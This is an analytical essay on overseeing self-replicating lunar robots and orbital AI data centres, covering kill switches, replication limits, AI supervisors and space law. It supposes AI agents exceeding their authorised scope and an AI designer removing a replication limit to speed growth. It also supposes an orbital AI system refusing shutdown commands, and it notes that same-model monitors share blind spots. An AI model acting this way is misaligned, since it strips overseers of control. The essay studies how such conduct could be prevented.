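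Hiring half a million operators where wages are low instead, at $10,000 a year each, would cost $5 billion a year. This makes teleoperation a serious alternative to autonomy, but it would still need a lot of bandwidth. If each robot sends one video stream of five megabits per second, 100,000 robots need 500 gigabits per second. A NASA laser link from lunar orbit carried 622 megabits per second in 2013, about an eight-hundredth of that. More and better lasers could provide the capacity, so bandwidth makes teleoperation more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

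The argument about asteroids holds for direct control, but it doesn't establish that robots need full autonomy. The Perseverance rover is sometimes just as far away, and people still choose its goals and approve its plans. People supervising asteroid robots this way couldn't step in during a task, and a robot that couldn't solve a problem would have to wait an hour or more for help.

So on the Moon, cost would take people away from the controls well before distance did, provided robots can manage with much less help. With one operator per hundred robots, each robot gets 36 seconds of attention an hour. If the average fault takes half an hour to fix, a robot can call for help only once every 50 hours. In practice, robots would have to call less often than that, because faults don't arrive evenly. A bad software update or a faulty batch of bearings could stop hundreds of robots on the same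 day. Neither Kim's session nor Perseverance is close to one person per hundred robots.

AI could answer some of the robots' calls for help. In *WayFinder* (2026), a robot that gets stuck sends its map and path history to an AI model that is told it is the supervisor. The model suggests an intermediate point to aim for, taking into account earlier suggestions that failed. This might work for navigation, but it wouldn't fix a hardware failure such as a broken gearbox, which needs a new part.

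Approving plans also takes time. The 2026 paper on lunar rovers proposes that a language model explain a planned route to people who don't know how the planning software works. This could help a supervisor who has only seconds per robot if the explanation is accurate, but the supervisor would have hardly any time to check it.

The savings from autonomy shrink quickly as each operator supervises more robots. In the example above, going from one operator per robot to one per hundred would save $49.5 billion a year. Dismissing the remaining 5,000 people would save only another $500 million a year, or $5,000 per robot. Saving wages alone would be a poor reason to leave 100,000 robots unsupervised, though a company might still do it for other reasons, such as avoiding delays from waiting for approval.

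## How people could oversee a growing robot workforce

A few thousand operators would cost a lunar company so little per robot that even a very large industry could keep people in charge. What these people could actually do is less clear, because the word "oversight" covers five different powers:

- **Directing** means setting goals for the robots.
- **Approving** means agreeing to a plan before a robot carries it out.
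- **Inspecting** means finding out what the machines have done and what state they are in.
- **Stopping** means halting one machine or all of them.
- **Correcting designs** means changing what the factory builds next.

### What a few people can still do

If the industry grows to two million robots and 1,000 people are on duty, each person is responsible for 2,000 robots and has 1.8 seconds an hour for each robot.

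People could direct a growing number of robots because one instruction can apply to all of them. People could also correct a design by changing its file, which would affect every machine built afterwards. If the industry doubles every year and retires few machines, half of all machines will have the new design, including any flaws nobody noticed, after one year and 97% will have it after five.

People could not approve every plan the robots make. Starlink satellites already make over 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year by themselves, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). That is about 34 an hour. At the same rate per satellite, a constellation of a million would make more than one every second. People can approve the rules for these manoeuvres but not each one. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) argues that even the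 rules are unsettled, because it's unclear who authorised the software to decide and within what limits.

People could inspect a random sample of the robots. If 1% of them have a certain fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty robot, however large the fleet is. But in a large fleet, the same sample would almost certainly miss a fault in a single robot. Missing it is more serious if the robots replicate themselves, because the faulty robot's descendants could inherit the fault.

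One signal could stop the whole industry if every machine receives and responds to it. Operators would hesitate to send it, because a long stop costs money and lets molten metal harden inside the smelters. They could stop a single misbehaving robot instead, but someone would first have to notice the misbehavior.

### Control through supplies

People can also control an industry through the things it needs. Most of these means of control weaken as closure rises:

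| Point of control | While the industry depends on Earth | At full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Withholding them stops growth once stocks run out | Lost, because the factory makes its own |
| Launches from Earth | Stopping them cuts off all imports | Lost, because the factory needs no imports |
| Software updates and design files | Operators decide what the machines can build | Lost if the machines can store or write their own |
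| Power | Operators can switch off a central plant | Lost if the machines build and run their own plants |
| Limit on copies | Each machine stops after a set number | Still works if every copy keeps the limit |

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose using two supplies as kill switches. One is table salt from Earth. Without it, Ellery's lunar factory could not make certain magnets for its motors or regenerate the chemicals it uses to refine metal. The other is a group of scarce metals, including tungsten, nickel and cobalt, which would come from a central site near the Moon's south pole. Without them, the factory would have no tool steel and no cathodes for its vacuum tubes.

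Both switches have weaknesses. The factory recycles its salt, so cutting off the supply would stop it from adding chemical plants but wouldn't shut down existing ones. The Moon also has a little chlorine, at an average of 44 parts per million according to Ellery, so 23 tonnes of regolith contain about a kilogram. NASA's IPEx digger should be able to move that much in two or three lunar days. The salt switch therefore works only while the machines have no process for extracting chlorine. Controlling the metals would require guarding the site, and on a Moon without people, another robot would have to do it.

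Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt switch wouldn't work on Mars and that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. They also consider letting only one central factory build robots. This would be the strictest control, but they reject it as impractical because it would give up most of the benefit of self-replication.

Commercial pressure also threatens all controls of this kind. A company that pays for imports wants to replace them, and if it succeeded, it would remove the controls too. To keep one, a government would have to require the industry to continue importing something it could make itself, and chips would be the obvious choice.

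### Keeping the instructions on Earth

Operators can withhold information as well as materials. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked out a way to do this for machines of molecular size. In his broadcast architecture, a central computer holds all the plans and sends step-by-step instructions to many simple constructors. Freitas and Merkle describe these constructors as "gutless wonders" that can barely follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.

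Von Neumann's machine carries its own instructions, as did the lunar factories designed for NASA in 1980. With broadcasting, the operators keep the instructions and transmit them to the constructors. This makes the constructors simpler and lets operators switch them to a new product at once. Freitas and Merkle also call this design "inherently safe", because a constructor can't do anything by itself. They compare it to a living cell, in which the nucleus keeps the DNA and sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build the proteins.

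The radio or laser link would not be the main obstacle on the Moon. The NASA team's highest estimate for the size of a lunar factory's program is a trillion bits. NASA's 2013 laser experiment sent data to lunar orbit at 20 megabits per second, which would be fast enough to send the whole program in 14 hours.

The main obstacle is that lunar robots can't be as simple as Merkle's constructors. Molecular constructors in identical surroundings can all make the same movement, but lunar diggers each meet different rocks. As a compromise, robots could drive, dig and weld by themselves but receive the design of a new machine only when they are about to build it. However, a robot with enough memory could record the design. One with good cameras and a capable AI might not even need the broadcast, because it could probably work out the design by studying its neighbour, much as Laing's machine examines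 itself. Broadcasting is therefore safe only if the constructors are simple, and growth on the Moon seems to need more complex ones.

Broadcasting also gives great power to whoever controls the transmitter, including anyone who steals its codes. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor guide to whether machines could run out of control or be hijacked. This seems right at least for hijacking, because a fleet that can't replicate but obeys any signal with the right code would be easier to steal than a replicating fleet that carries its own plans.

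### A limit on the number of copies

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposed a limit on replication built into the machines, so it could still work at full closure, when they make all their own parts. The limit is modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides until the cell stops dividing.

Ellery would store the machine's program in magnetic core memory, an old technology that resists radiation and holds each bit in a small magnetic ring. This memory would have a tail of blank cells. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one cell from its tail, and its offspring start with the shortened tail. A machine with no tail left can't replicate.

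With two offspring per generation, as in Ellery's calculation of 2017, a tail of 13 cells limits the population to 3¹³, or about 1.6 million machines. The result is very sensitive to the length of the tail, because 24 cells would allow about 280 billion. (Ellery gives 424 billion, apparently because he adds up the totals of all generations and so counts surviving parents more than once.)

Making two offspring requires another counter to stop the machine after the second copy. If that counter sticks, the machine can keep making copies without shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells regain the ability to maintain their telomeres and divide without limit. A machine that makes one copy per generation doesn't need the extra counter, but the population takes 20 or 21 generations to reach the same size. At six months per generation, the safer design would take about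 four years longer.

As a last defence, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus in each machine's memory and activating it if the machine starts a third copy of itself. The virus would change the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings and not control anything. Ellery considered setting all the connections to zero instead, but thin metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits.

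The proposal has two practical problems. First, core memory is bulky. At the density Ellery gives for the 1960s, a program of ten billion bits would fill 10,000 cubic metres, or about four Olympic swimming pools. Second, the counter works only if each machine copies itself. Metzger's network of specialised machines has no generations to count, so a limit would depend on an accurate register of everything the industry builds.

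Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or be damaged after making a finite number of copies. The population would still grow, though, if replicators copied themselves faster than they wore out.

### Copying errors

A built-in limit is useless if a copying error deletes it. Suppose the program has 10 billion bits, the chance of an error is one in 10¹⁵ per bit, and a line of descent runs for 100 generations. The expected number of errors is:

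10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 100 = 0.001

There is therefore about one chance in a thousand that the last machine in the line has even one wrong bit.

According to Ellery and Eiben, space systems routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits, while one in 10¹⁵ is "desirable". Human cells make about one error per 10⁸ letters when they copy DNA. At one error in 10⁹ bits, each copy of the program would contain ten new errors, and about a thousand would accumulate after 100 generations.

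Redundancy can close this gap. If a machine keeps three copies of its program and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error gets through only when two copies are wrong in the same place. If errors are independent and affect one bit in 10⁹, this happens about three times in 10¹⁸ bits, which is better than required. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies and several layers of error-correcting code.

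The figure of 0.001 applies to a single line of descent. Building a population of 1.6 million takes about 1.6 million copies, which would contain about 16 errors even at a rate of one in 10¹⁵. Most would probably do nothing or disable the machine. Ellery and Eiben raise the possibility of a program in which every error disables the machine, so that no mutant could reproduce. A factory could also compare each copy with the original before switching on the new machine. Accidental mutation therefore looks manageable.

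### Changes made on purpose

Error correction ensures that the copy matches the original, so it doesn't protect against changes to the original. Metzger's plan requires such changes in every generation of equipment. If an AI system designs them and has instructions to speed up growth, it might remove the tail of blank memory because the tail slows production. The error-correcting code would then reproduce the new design perfectly.

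Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by fixing the settings of the neural networks in advance, so that the machines couldn't learn. The machines could receive messages but not send any to each other. But such machines would cope badly with surprises, and some adjustment is unavoidable because no two printed circuits are exactly alike. Ellery and Eiben doubt that people could allow learning and keep it within bounds. They write that "partial control is no control" and that it's more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion.

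This is too strong as a general rule. People who approve every new design but not every movement have only partial control, yet they could catch the missing tail. Design files are also the only thing people can still manage to approve as the workforce grows. If a factory makes a thousand kinds of parts and changes a tenth of them every year, reviewers have about two changes a week to examine, whether there are a hundred robots or two million. The machines could reject any file without the reviewers' digital signature. The hard part would still be understanding what a change by a very capable designer will do.

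### The dispute over interstellar probes

Some scientists have argued that nobody should build self-replicating machines. The best-known version comes from a dispute in the early 1980s about extraterrestrial life. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced civilisation would explore the Galaxy with probes that copy themselves at each star. We haven't seen any, so he concluded that no such civilisations exist. The journal editorial *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* (2022) mentions an estimate that even slow probes would explore a significant fraction of the Galaxy within 18 million years, a tiny part of its age.

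The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had underestimated how fast the probes would multiply, and that unchecked probes would by now have begun to consume most of the Galaxy's mass. Sagan and Newman concluded that an intelligent species would never build them and would destroy any that it found. Freitas thought both sides credited the probes with unrealistic abilities, and that more modest probes could exist without our noticing.

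Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if every civilisation holds back from building self-replicating probes like Tipler's. Restraint on the Moon would likewise fail if a single company or government built self-replicating machines. Ellery thinks these machines are too useful for people to give up, so the effort should go into safeguards.

Interstellar probes are the hardest robots to safeguard. Nobody could withhold salt or chips from them, and Ellery writes that only error correction would work, of the methods he and Eiben had examined. Ellery and Eiben note that error correction may only slow evolution, since errors will eventually appear if a population keeps growing. On the Moon, though, people could inspect a suspect factory or land equipment to disable it.

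### AI systems that supervise AI systems

If 1,000 people can't watch two million robots, software has to do it. It can read every robot's records and react at once, leaving people to concentrate on the cases it can't settle. With one AI supervisor for every 100 robots, the industry would have 20,000 AI supervisors. If each referred one case an hour, each person on duty would receive 20 cases an hour and have three minutes for each. That is still a short time, but much longer than the 1.8 seconds an hour they could give each robot if they watched the robots themselves.

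The main objection is that robots and their supervisors may make the same mistakes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the supervisor misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their errors are independent, one plan in 100,000 is both dangerous and approved. But if the supervisor is a copy of the model that made the plan, it may have the same blind spot and miss nearly every dangerous plan, so the rate stays close to one in 1,000. Majority voting among three copies of data in memory has the same weakness, because if the original was faulty, all three copies contain the same error.

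In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had acted beyond their authorised scope. An AI supervisor trained the same way as such an agent might allow this behaviour even if it noticed.

AI supervisors from a different company would help, although both companies may have trained their models on much of the same data. Simple instruments, such as a power meter or a scale at the factory exit, are more independent because they don't need AI, and they can show that the factory is making more machines than reported. People can also plant known faults and count how many the supervisor finds, but this tests it only for faults they thought of. With thousands of robots per person, there seems to be no alternative to AI supervisors, but they would give little protection to a company that used a single model for everything.

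### Data centres that nobody can visit

Orbital data centres raise the same questions as self-replicating robots about how to inspect and stop machines that people can't reach. On the ground, a government can cut a data centre's power or send in troops. Leicht, in *Escape Velocity*, points out that neither works in orbit, where each satellite makes its own electricity. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) goes further, claiming that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected".

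Inspectors can examine a satellite before launch but not afterwards. Forethought notes that satellites are unusually easy to observe, and the size of the solar panels would show roughly how much computing power a satellite has, but not what its chips are computing. Lowy Institute's *Data centres in space won’t escape conflict on Earth* calls on operators to publish their satellite counts, orbits and dependence on ground stations. This would help outsiders count the fleet, but they would still need the operator's records to know what it does. Auditors could do much of their ordinary work remotely, as they can for a data centre on the ground, but they couldn't check the hardware if they didn't trust those records. Thieves couldn't reach the hardware either, and Forethought expects AI models to be harder to steal from orbit.

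The claims about shutdown and sanctions are too strong when the operator cooperates. An operator that can send its satellites work can also send them a command to stop. SpaceX has staff, money and launch sites in the United States, whose government has a legal duty to supervise the company and could order a shutdown. Most other governments couldn't, though they could bar the company from their markets.

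It would be much harder if the operator refused, or if an AI system running on the satellites stopped accepting commands. A government would then have a few poor options:

- **Seizing ground stations** would cut off customers, but the chips would keep running. Leicht doubts that this gives lasting leverage, because an operator can switch to a backup site. Starmind's links through Starlink and its backup radio link would make it harder still to isolate.
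- **Jamming** has had mixed results. Forethought reports that an Iranian campaign in 2026 raised Starlink's data losses above 80%, and that SpaceX brought them down to about 10% in some areas. Jamming could also block the command to shut down.
- **Anti-satellite weapons** cost tens of millions of dollars each, according to Forethought, while a satellite costs a few million. Even at $10 million a shot, destroying a million satellites one by one would cost $10 trillion. The debris could make the orbits unusable for everyone.

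Leicht nevertheless suggests that governments may need such weapons to deter each other from reckless uses of AI in orbit. The threat might work because the owner of the largest constellation has the most to lose from debris. The weapons would be a bad response to a malfunction, since a government would have to choose between doing nothing and wrecking the orbits its own satellites use.

Leicht would therefore require a remote kill switch before large constellations go up, and perhaps a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission to run. For example, each satellite could need a new coded permit every 24 hours. A constellation would then stop within a day if it cut itself off, but also if an enemy blocked its permits for that long. Permits that lasted a month would make jamming less effective, but would let a runaway constellation operate for up to a month.

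The switch would have to be built into the chip so that software running on the chip couldn't remove it. It could work in lunar robots too, as long as their chips came from Earth. Members of the US Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, but Leicht objects that a law is no help after launch if nobody can reach the machines. He also warns that this kind of remote control would concentrate power, so the rules for using it should be set beforehand.

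It isn't clear which American agency would have the power to shut down a dangerous AI system. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) describes how the FCC licenses satellites and their radio frequencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees launches, and a third agency coordinates government use of frequencies. Tokos finds too little coordination between them and proposes a joint task force. None of these roles was designed for deciding when an AI system has become too dangerous to run.

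Leicht expects launch sites to become the most important point of control, because operators must keep replacing old satellites. But a launch ban would work slowly. Forethought estimates that an orbital data centre would lose about 9% of its computing power a year to failures that nobody can repair, so if all launches stopped, 62% would still be working after five years, the lifetime it assumes for the satellites. A ban could put pressure on a company that kept breaking the rules, but it would not help in an emergency. If a lunar factory built the satellites and a mass driver launched them, governments on Earth would lose even this control, except over the chips that the factory still had to import.

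## Who is legally responsible and what can be owned

A government can ban launches or require a kill switch only if it has legal authority over the operator. In space, most of that authority goes back to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Five of its articles matter most for robotic industry:

- **Article II** rules out national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
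- **Article VI** makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Each company needs "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.
- **Article VII** makes a launching State liable for damage that its object does to other states. A launching State is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility.
- **Article VIII** gives the state that registers a launched object jurisdiction and control over it. Owners keep their property in space, including things "constructed on a celestial body".
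- **Article IX** requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests and to avoid harmful contamination. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with others must consult them first.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, which international law doesn't normally do. If SpaceX ran a robotic factory on the Moon, the United States would be responsible for it.

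The Liability Convention of 1972 adds two standards for damage. If a space object hurts someone on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching State pays whether or not anyone was careless. If it damages another state's space object in space, the launching State pays only if the damage is due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible", and the convention doesn't define fault.

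### A satellite that no person built

Suppose an American company launches a seed factory from Texas and lands it on the Moon. Its robots build more robots, and the second generation builds a mass driver and a satellite. The mass driver sends the satellite towards Earth orbit, where it wrecks a Japanese weather satellite, and Japan wants compensation.

Japan would first have to show that the thing that hit its satellite was a space object. The convention's definition hardly helps, since it specifies only that the term includes component parts and the launch vehicle. Japan should still win this point, because a mass driver launches things in the ordinary sense of the word. The American government could argue that the drafters meant only objects launched from Earth, but the text has no such limit.

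The convention would be harder to apply to a robot that was built on the Moon and never left it. If one of the original diggers from Texas drove into a Japanese rover, the convention would clearly apply. If an identical digger made on the Moon did the same, it might not, because nobody launched that digger. A court could treat the second digger as a component of the original factory, but this argument becomes less convincing with every generation of machines.

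Japan would then need a launching State. For rockets that take off from Earth there is always at least one, because every launch site on land is in some country's territory. The Moon has no territory in this sense:

| A state is a launching State if it | Rocket from Texas | Mass driver on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Launches the object | Unclear if a private company does it | Equally unclear |
| Procures the launch | Only if the state orders it | Only if the state orders it |
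| Provides the territory | Yes, the United States | No state can, because of Article II |
| Provides the facility | Yes, if it is a government site | Unclear if a private company owns the track |

Japan's best argument is that Article VI already treats the company's activities as American, so its launch counts as an American launch. The United States could reply that Articles VI and VII are separate rules, and that the drafters would have mentioned private launches in Article VII if they had wanted to include them. The purpose of the convention favours Japan, since under the American reading a company could escape the liability rules by moving its launch site to the Moon.

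Registration might settle the question. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching State can register an object, so the United States could hardly register the satellite and then deny being a launching State. A government that fears liability therefore has a reason not to register lunar-made satellites. If they went unregistered, no state would have clear jurisdiction over them under Article VIII either.

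Another possibility is to hold whoever launched the seed liable for everything its descendants launch. This would ensure that somebody pays, but it could be very harsh. A country that let a foreign company use its launch site once would remain liable decades later for a million satellites. A more sensible rule would require the state that authorises the factory to declare itself the launching State of whatever the factory launches. The state could make this a condition of the licence and require the company to carry insurance.

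### Fault without a decision by a person

Even if there is a launching State, Japan would have to prove fault. A robot isn't a "person" under the convention, so Japan would have to find a mistake by the company's staff or by the government that supervised them. In most legal systems, people are at fault if they took less care than they should have, even if they didn't intend the collision and the lapse happened long before it.

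Whether there was fault depends on how the crash happened. If the company received a warning about the close approach but nobody had set up the software to act on it, there was fault. If an AI system had changed the satellite's thruster design and the company approved the change without a test, there was probably fault too, although Japan would need the factory's records to prove it. If the company tested the design thoroughly, engineers elsewhere would have approved it, and it failed in a way that none of them foresaw, there was probably no fault, and Japan would bear the loss.

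The third version will become more common if AI systems design things that people can't fully check. For a fleet of satellites near other countries' spacecraft, approving a design that nobody understands seems careless in itself, even if the state argues that it isn't at fault because no human could have understood the design. No court has decided this question.

A fair standard of reasonable care would have to become stricter as a satellite fleet grows. Operators commonly move a satellite when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds one in 10,000. If each of a million satellites had one approach a year just below that limit and did not manoeuvre, there would be about 100 collisions a year, even though every operator had followed the usual practice.

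Past cases offer little guidance. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars without admitting liability. Fault didn't matter in that case because the damage was on the ground. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite and a working American one, Iridium 33, destroyed each other in orbit, but neither government brought a claim. If Japan brought a claim, it would have to do so through diplomatic channels. A claims commission could follow, but its decision would be binding only if both states had agreed to be bound. Japan could also argue that the United States had broken its duty to supervise under Article VI. That argument avoids the question of who launched the satellite, but it again requires proof that somebody failed to do their job.

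### What the Starmind licence allows

The United States carries out part of its duty to supervise through the FCC, whose order of 25 November 2026 on Starmind is the first American authorisation for orbital data centres. It has more conditions than the headline number of a million satellites suggests. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives four deadlines, which imply the following pace:

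| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average increase per day since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

If SpaceX did only what the deadlines require, the last stage would take about 14 Starship flights a day, at two tonnes per satellite and 100 tonnes per flight, not counting replacements for satellites that wear out. SpaceX can start earlier and spread out the work. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that missing a deadline would invalidate the authorisation, while TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* reports only that it could.

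The deadlines are lenient at the start. Under the FCC's old rules, an operator had six years to deploy half its satellites and had to post a bond that it would lose if it missed that deadline, as National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) explains. For SpaceX that would have meant 500,000 satellites by late 2032. In July 2026 the FCC adopted new rules that drop the bond for many constellations and follow the schedule of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Starmind's four deadlines match the ITU's schedule.

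The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If it does so in the third quarter of 2027, as Musk predicts, the licence would expire in 2042, less than two years after the deadline for the full constellation. An early start therefore gives SpaceX more time to build but less time to use the finished network before renewal.

Most of the uncertainty concerns altitude. The licence covers 500 to 1,002 kilometres, but the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, where all satellites are to burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports from SpaceX's documents that the constellation consists of 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. Nearly all of it would therefore fly above the altitudes covered by the accepted plan.

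SpaceX wanted permission to send some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbits around the Sun. It submitted impact test results that it said showed the light, flexible solar panels would break up with little debris. The dense parts, such as batteries, electronics and engines, are more dangerous. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and put off the decision.

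Reports differ on which satellites require a further application from SpaceX. IBTimes UK writes that SpaceX must file one, with a final debris plan, before it deploys any satellite above 600 kilometres. By that account, the FCC has nominally approved a million satellites, but hardly any in the orbits where SpaceX wants them. According to *Орбита не резиновая*, SpaceX needs the further application only for satellites that it won't bring down through the atmosphere. It could then fly the whole constellation without one if it burned up every satellite. If each satellite lasted five years, 200,000 would burn up each year. That would be 400,000 tonnes a year, or about 1,100 tonnes a day, compared with roughly 50 tonnes a day from meteoroids.

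### A licence for a backup radio

The satellites are meant to communicate by laser, but the FCC's power comes from its control of radio. SpaceX may use two radio bands, one in each direction, for backup and emergency control. It has to stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference, and it can't complain about interference from others. TechRadar reports that it must also coordinate with federal agencies before using the space-to-ground band.

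In a letter of 29 May, SpaceX (2026) had warned against special restrictions on this link. It argued that a satellite would use the radio only when something was already wrong, so a restriction could mean losing the satellite. This concern is reasonable and also applies to oversight, because if the laser link fails, the radio may be the only way to send a shutdown command.

The arrangement also means the FCC's authority over a million satellites depends on a radio they would rarely use, because the FCC doesn't license laser links. A constellation with no radio might not need its permission, although flying without a backup radio would be reckless.

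### The objections and the FCC's answers

The FCC accepted the application and took comments on it until 6 March (FCC, 2026). Amazon's satellite company, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the application, but it rejected all three petitions.

Amazon, which is building a competitor to Starlink, called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". According to Mint's *SpaceX gets FCC nod for 1 million orbital compute modules* (2026), Amazon argued that construction would take centuries and that SpaceX had given too little detail. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, replied that Amazon was behind on its own satellites. He was right, but that didn't make SpaceX's schedule more believable. The deadlines are a better answer to Amazon's objection, although SpaceX won't face a demanding one until 2035.

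Opponents also raised concerns about collisions and failed disposals. The Los Angeles Times reports that SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them to their final orbits, so that those that fail early come down sooner. SpaceX must also report close approaches, changes of course, failed satellites and re-entries every six months, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). These reports would help the FCC notice a rising failure rate, but SpaceX might be adding more than 600 satellites a day, so 120,000 more could be in orbit before the next report.

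The astronomers complained that reflected sunlight would spoil images, radio emissions would disturb radio telescopes, and heat from the chips would brighten the sky for infrared telescopes. The FCC accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation on reflected sunlight. The society objected that the licence doesn't formally require this, and that no other licensing agency can protect optical and infrared astronomy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The astronomers credit SpaceX with making Starlink's satellites less disruptive, but darker paint or a different angle won't remove the waste heat.

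Environmental groups attacked the FCC for approving Starmind without an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions, and the law group Earthjustice had petitioned the FCC to comply with it before licensing any orbital data centres. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (Conley, 2026) quotes an Earthjustice attorney who accused the agency of ignoring the law "so blatantly".

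A lawsuit on this ground would be difficult. Opponents of an earlier Starlink licence made a similar argument, and the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the FCC. That licence covered thousands of satellites, though, and a judge might rule differently on a million. The FCC may also remove this ground for suing. Pirate Wires reported that the FCC would vote on 30 September on exempting space operations from NEPA altogether, and that it expected the rules to pass.

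### Who would license a lunar factory

The FCC looked at frequencies, debris and deadlines. It didn't examine the safety of the AI models on the satellites or whether the business could be profitable. It also doesn't license cooling systems, although the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, said in April 2026 that heat was a major challenge for orbital data centres.

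The gap between the agencies' responsibilities would be even clearer for a lunar factory. The FCC would license its radios. The FAA would license the rocket and review the cargo for risks to safety, national security and treaty obligations, as it did in 2016 for a small Moon Express lunar lander that never flew. The review takes place once, before launch, and covers the seed factory as it leaves Earth. It does not require the company to seek another review after the robots have built a second factory.

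The FAA couldn't license the mass driver either, because American law defines a launch as one "from Earth". So an American company might need government approval to launch the first 100 tonnes of equipment from Earth, but approval only for radio frequencies when it launches the next million tonnes of satellites with the mass driver. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty of "continuing supervision" in Article VI.

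In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising missions that existing rules don't clearly cover. A lunar factory is an obvious candidate. If the factory could copy itself, the authorising agency would need to do more than approve it once at the start. It would also need to approve design changes, limit the total mass of equipment or the number of robots, and require a new application when the factory reached that limit.

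### Who owns what the robots dig up

A 2015 US law entitles American citizens, including companies, to own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. It also disclaims any American sovereignty over the Moon. Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) have passed similar laws.

Critics argue that a state can't give away what it doesn't own, and that granting property in lunar metal is appropriation by "other means" under Article II. Supporters compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. States have also treated the lunar samples they brought back as their property, and few governments objected. The fishing comparison is persuasive for a few tonnes of regolith but weaker for polar ice, which may be limited and, unlike fish, wouldn't replenish itself. Deep-seabed minerals are a closer match, and most countries accept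 an international authority that grants the rights to mine them.

The 1979 Moon Agreement would have created something like this for the Moon. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system once mining is about to become feasible. Only 17 countries belong to it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, so it doesn't bind anyone likely to build a lunar factory soon.

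The United States has instead promoted the Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments from 2020 that aren't legally binding. More than 60 countries have signed them, but not China or Russia. Signatories agree that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation.

A UN working group is looking for principles that both camps could accept. It belongs to the legal subcommittee of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which normally decides by consensus. The group began discussing a draft in 2025 and is due to finish in 2027. Its principles would be recommendations, so they might shape national licences but wouldn't give anyone legal title to land in space.

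Under the laws passed in 2015 and later, ownership of material begins only once it has been extracted. A company that spends years finding an ice deposit has no exclusive right to it, and a rival may start digging beside it. Under Article VIII, the company does own any robots made from its own metal, but not the ground they stand on.

### Holding the sunlight without owning the ground

In practice, a company may not need to own the ground it works on, because the Artemis Accords provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where other people's activities could cause harmful interference. The operator's state announces and explains the zone, and others are supposed to coordinate before entering. Such zones are useful because a landing can damage equipment nearby. In 1969, Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from an old American probe, and its exhaust sandblasted the probe.

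But a safety zone can have much the same effect as a property claim. A circular zone with a radius of one kilometre covers 3.1 square kilometres, so if the best polar ground came to ten square kilometres, three such zones would have almost the same total area. Every new smelter or landing pad would need its own margin, so the operator of a growing robot base would have a good technical reason for each extension and would never have to claim ownership of the ridge.

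Solar panels can exclude neighbours by shading them, even without a zone. At the Moon's poles the Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon. With the Sun at that height, a wall of panels ten metres tall casts a shadow about 380 metres long (10 / tan(1.5°)), which sweeps around the wall once a month. Whoever builds first takes some of the light from everyone nearby. Latecomers could build taller towers, but those would shade the first base.

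The treaty gives latecomers some arguments. Article I guarantees free access to all areas of the Moon. Article IX would require the first operator's state to consult a neighbour whose light it was about to block. Under Article XII, a state can visit another's lunar station after giving notice, on the basis of reciprocity. Under the accords, safety zones should also be reasonable in size and end when the operation does. But consultation doesn't require agreement, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over the dispute. China has made no commitment to respect an American zone, and both countries want to build near the south pole.

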